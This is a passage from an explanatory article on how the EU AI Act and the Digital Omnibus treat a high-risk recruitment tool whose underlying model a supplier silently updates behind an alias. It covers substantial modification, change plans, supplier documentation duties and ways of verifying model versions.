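The high-risk duties have not started yet. Under the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI covered by certain EU product safety laws, including those on medical devices. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, gives these dates.

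Lawmakers say in the preamble, published on EUR-Lex, that they postponed the duties partly because technical standards were late. The preamble still described the standards as delayed in July 2026. A company that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Without a standard, a vendor has to work out for itself how much accuracy is enough.

A tool already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly, though vendors of tools for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives vendors a reason to freeze their products. If the recruitment tool goes on sale in 2027 with a snapshot and the supplier retires that snapshot in 2028, the vendor has to move to another model. The law leaves open whether a new model is a significant change of design, but if it is, all the high-risk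 duties apply at once. If the tool uses an alias instead, the supplier could change the model behind it and end the exemption without the vendor knowing.

### What counts as a substantial modification

After the duties start, the vendor has to repeat its conformity assessment whenever the tool undergoes a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as a change after the system reaches the market that is "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change counts only if it also affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose.

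A new model that ranks the same CVs for the same jobs doesn't change the tool's purpose, so the vendor has to determine whether the new model affects compliance. Suppose that in the vendor's original tests, the tool agreed with experienced recruiters on 84% of CVs and shortlisted 20% of both men and women with similar qualifications. With the new model, it agrees on 88% of CVs but shortlists 20% of the men and 15% of the women. The tool is more accurate on average, but the vendor can no longer use the original results as evidence that it treats men and women alike.

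This change would probably be substantial under Schnurr's proposed criteria for future guidance, which include a significant effect on bias. A change of half a point in each figure probably wouldn't be, but there is no official threshold between the two.

The vendor also needs enough test CVs to detect the difference. With 200 from each group, chance alone would produce a gap of five points or more about 20% of the time. With 1,000 from each, that falls to about 0.3%.

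The preamble to the Act sets a lower threshold for a new assessment than the definition does. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a change that "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system or software architecture, calls for a new assessment. This is close to the encyclopedia's idea of a qualified environment. Almost any new model may affect compliance, so a vendor who followed the preamble would reassess after nearly every update. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, so a vendor could reasonably argue that the change must actually affect compliance, though it would still have to run tests to find out whether it did.

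A new assessment can reuse some earlier evidence. Schnurr points to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, under which companies need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. The vendor could keep its evidence for the upload page and the screen where a recruiter reviews the ranking. Reusing results from any test that involves the model would be much harder to justify, because retraining can have widespread effects.

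Official guidance on this is incomplete. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission published draft guidelines, which are not strictly binding, on 19 May 2026. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) points out that the draft only helps companies decide whether a system is high-risk. In June the Commission's AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

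Schnurr suggests that the office borrow from related laws. EU guidance on medical devices has a flowchart and examples of significant and minor software changes. In draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, the question is whether an update brings risks that the original assessment did not anticipate. Schnurr also wants routine updates to stay outside the regime, so that vendors aren't afraid to improve their products. The paper comes from a programme that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from that approach. The argument is still sound as far as it goes, because under the FIPS rules repairing a fault can be more burdensome than leaving it alone.

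### Changes planned in advance

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that "continue to learn" after they reach the market. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the vendor determined it in advance, assessed it and described it in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's change control plans, except that no regulator approves the recruitment vendor's plan.

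Lawyers could disagree about whether the exception covers a new model behind an alias. The recruitment tool doesn't learn from the CVs it reads. The supplier trains the new model elsewhere and swaps it in. The preamble describes learning as a system "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", and it is hard to describe the supplier's swap that way.

The vendor's second argument is that the definition of a substantial modification already excludes every change the vendor foresaw or planned, whether or not the system learns. An opponent would reply that this reading makes the special exception for learning systems redundant, and lawmakers presumably meant it to add something. Schnurr treats both routes as possible for a vendor that swaps the underlying model. The vendor's reading seems better because the definition is not limited to learning systems, but no court or official guideline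 had confirmed it by June 2026.

Even if the vendor is right, it has to decide how precise its plan must be. Anyone who uses an alias can foresee that the supplier will update the model, so if the plan only had to say that, the vendor could exempt every future model from reassessment. Schnurr notes that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, so a credible plan would state the tests and pass marks for a new model.

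Small updates can also add up. If each of five new models lowers the share of women on the shortlist by one percentage point, the vendor might reasonably call each update minor, although together they produce the five-point gap. Schnurr suggests periodic reassessment to catch this, while acknowledging the extra work for vendors.

A planned change to one product can also cause problems in another company's product. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first system recalibrates it under a plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But a given score now means something different, so the ward alarm may miss patients who are getting worse. The alarm's maker has changed nothing, and neither product, considered separately, has undergone a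 substantial modification.

### What the model supplier owes the vendor

Article 25(4) requires the vendor and the model supplier to have a written agreement specifying the "necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" the vendor needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added AI models to the supplies this covers and made breaches punishable by fines. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that negotiators in the European Parliament wanted both changes. The duty to have an agreement starts on the same dates as the vendor's own duties.

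The article doesn't list advance notice of updates, but there is a good argument that it requires notice anyway, because a vendor can't reassess a change it hasn't heard about. A supplier could answer that publishing a changelog gives the vendor enough information. The AI Office may recommend voluntary contract terms, which would be a natural place to settle the point.

Two kinds of vendor may struggle to get an agreement. Schnurr (2026) notes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that a vendor who reaches a model through a cloud company may have a contract with that company but not with the model's maker. Article 25(4) exempts most free and open-source components but not general-purpose models, so on a literal reading a vendor who downloads a model's published weights also needs a written agreement with its developer, who may not know the vendor exists.

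If the vendor has instead adapted a finished general-purpose system, such as a chat assistant, for recruitment, Article 25(2) requires the original company to share technical documentation and known limitations and failure modes, and to give access for testing. The company can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Article 25(4) has no such opt-out, and Schnurr finds it unclear whether a company that forbids high-risk use would still have to help under that article.

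Article 53 applies to suppliers of general-purpose models whether or not the customer's product is high-risk. The supplier must "draw up, keep up-to-date and make available" documentation for companies that plan to build on its model, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 53*. The supplier may protect its trade secrets. The duty has applied since August 2025, so the recruitment vendor can already rely on it. But a supplier could arguably comply by revising a web page on the day it moves the alias.

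The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models deals with updates in a similar way. Suppliers that sign it agree to revise their documentation when they update a model and to keep earlier versions of that documentation. An assessor could use those versions to see what the supplier had disclosed when the vendor ran its tests. Suppliers can rely on the code to show that they meet their own duties, but it gives them no legal presumption of conformity.

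If a supplier neglects its documentation, the vendor can complain to the European Commission. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes the procedure. A complaint may lead to better documentation later, but the vendor still has to decide whether to keep its tool running in the meantime.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models address a different problem, which is when a company that modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a model provider. According to Schnurr, this happens only if the company significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models). A vendor that lightly fine-tunes a model on old CVs would therefore probably not take on the supplier's duties, but it would still have to assess the effect on its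 recruitment tool.

### When the alias moves

On 1 March 2028 the supplier points the alias at a new version. The vendor hasn't changed its code, but the tool starts ranking applicants with the model that shortlists fewer women.

| Question | What the law settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the modification? | A third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider | Whether a supplier that updates its own model has modified the vendor's tool |
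| Did the vendor foresee it? | A change outside the first assessment can be substantial | How specific the vendor's plan must be |
| Who knows about it? | The supplier must keep its documentation up to date | Whether the supplier must warn the vendor first |
| Who must reassess? | The provider of the modified tool | How large an effect on compliance makes this necessary |

The more sensible answer to the first question is that the vendor remains responsible, since it built a tool that accepts whichever model the alias names. A vendor would be unwise to plan on any other answer. Read literally, however, Article 25 could make the supplier the new provider of the recruitment tool and release the vendor from that role, because the supplier is a third party whose update changed how the tool behaves. By moving one alias, a supplier could then become responsible for thousands of products it has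 never seen.

The vendor then has to assess the modified tool as a new system, even if only existing customers keep using it. By the time the vendor learns of the change, the tool may already have ranked hundreds of people with the new model. The vendor can pause the tool or switch to a snapshot of the old model, if the supplier still offers one. If it had named a snapshot from the start, it could have done the assessment before switching to the new model.

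The supplier might change the model for only some applicants, in an A/B test like OpenAI's. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Real-world testing of a high-risk system normally requires a plan, registration and the participants' informed consent. Schnurr considers it unclear whether a trial inside an existing service counts as research on the new version or as use of a modified product. A retailer's applicants could take part in such a trial without the retailer or the vendor knowing.

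### A duty to inform and a way to check

Freezing the recruitment tool would prevent the change on 1 March, but it wouldn't reveal a bias that had been there from the start. The Act requires vendors to monitor their products after release, and the Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. The Act also gives the supplier a legal reason to help the vendor, which DeepSeek's changelog, for example, didn't provide.

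Even under these duties, a supplier can't warn the vendor of faults it hasn't found, such as Claude's compiler error. If a supplier breaks its agreement and says nothing, an authority can fine it only after somebody has discovered the change. Neither Article 25 nor Article 53 expressly gives the vendor a hash, an attestation or any other way to check which model answered.

The vendor can ask for some of this in the written agreement. The most useful term would probably require an exact version number in every response, covering the filters and system prompt as well as the weights. The vendor would still have to trust the supplier's numbering, but it could stop the tool automatically when the number changed.

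It could also show which model made a particular decision. Suppose an applicant whom the tool ranked low on 2 March complains of discrimination. If the vendor's log contains only the alias, and the supplier was then moving customers to the new version over several days, the vendor can't tell which model ranked that applicant, or which of its two sets of test results applies.
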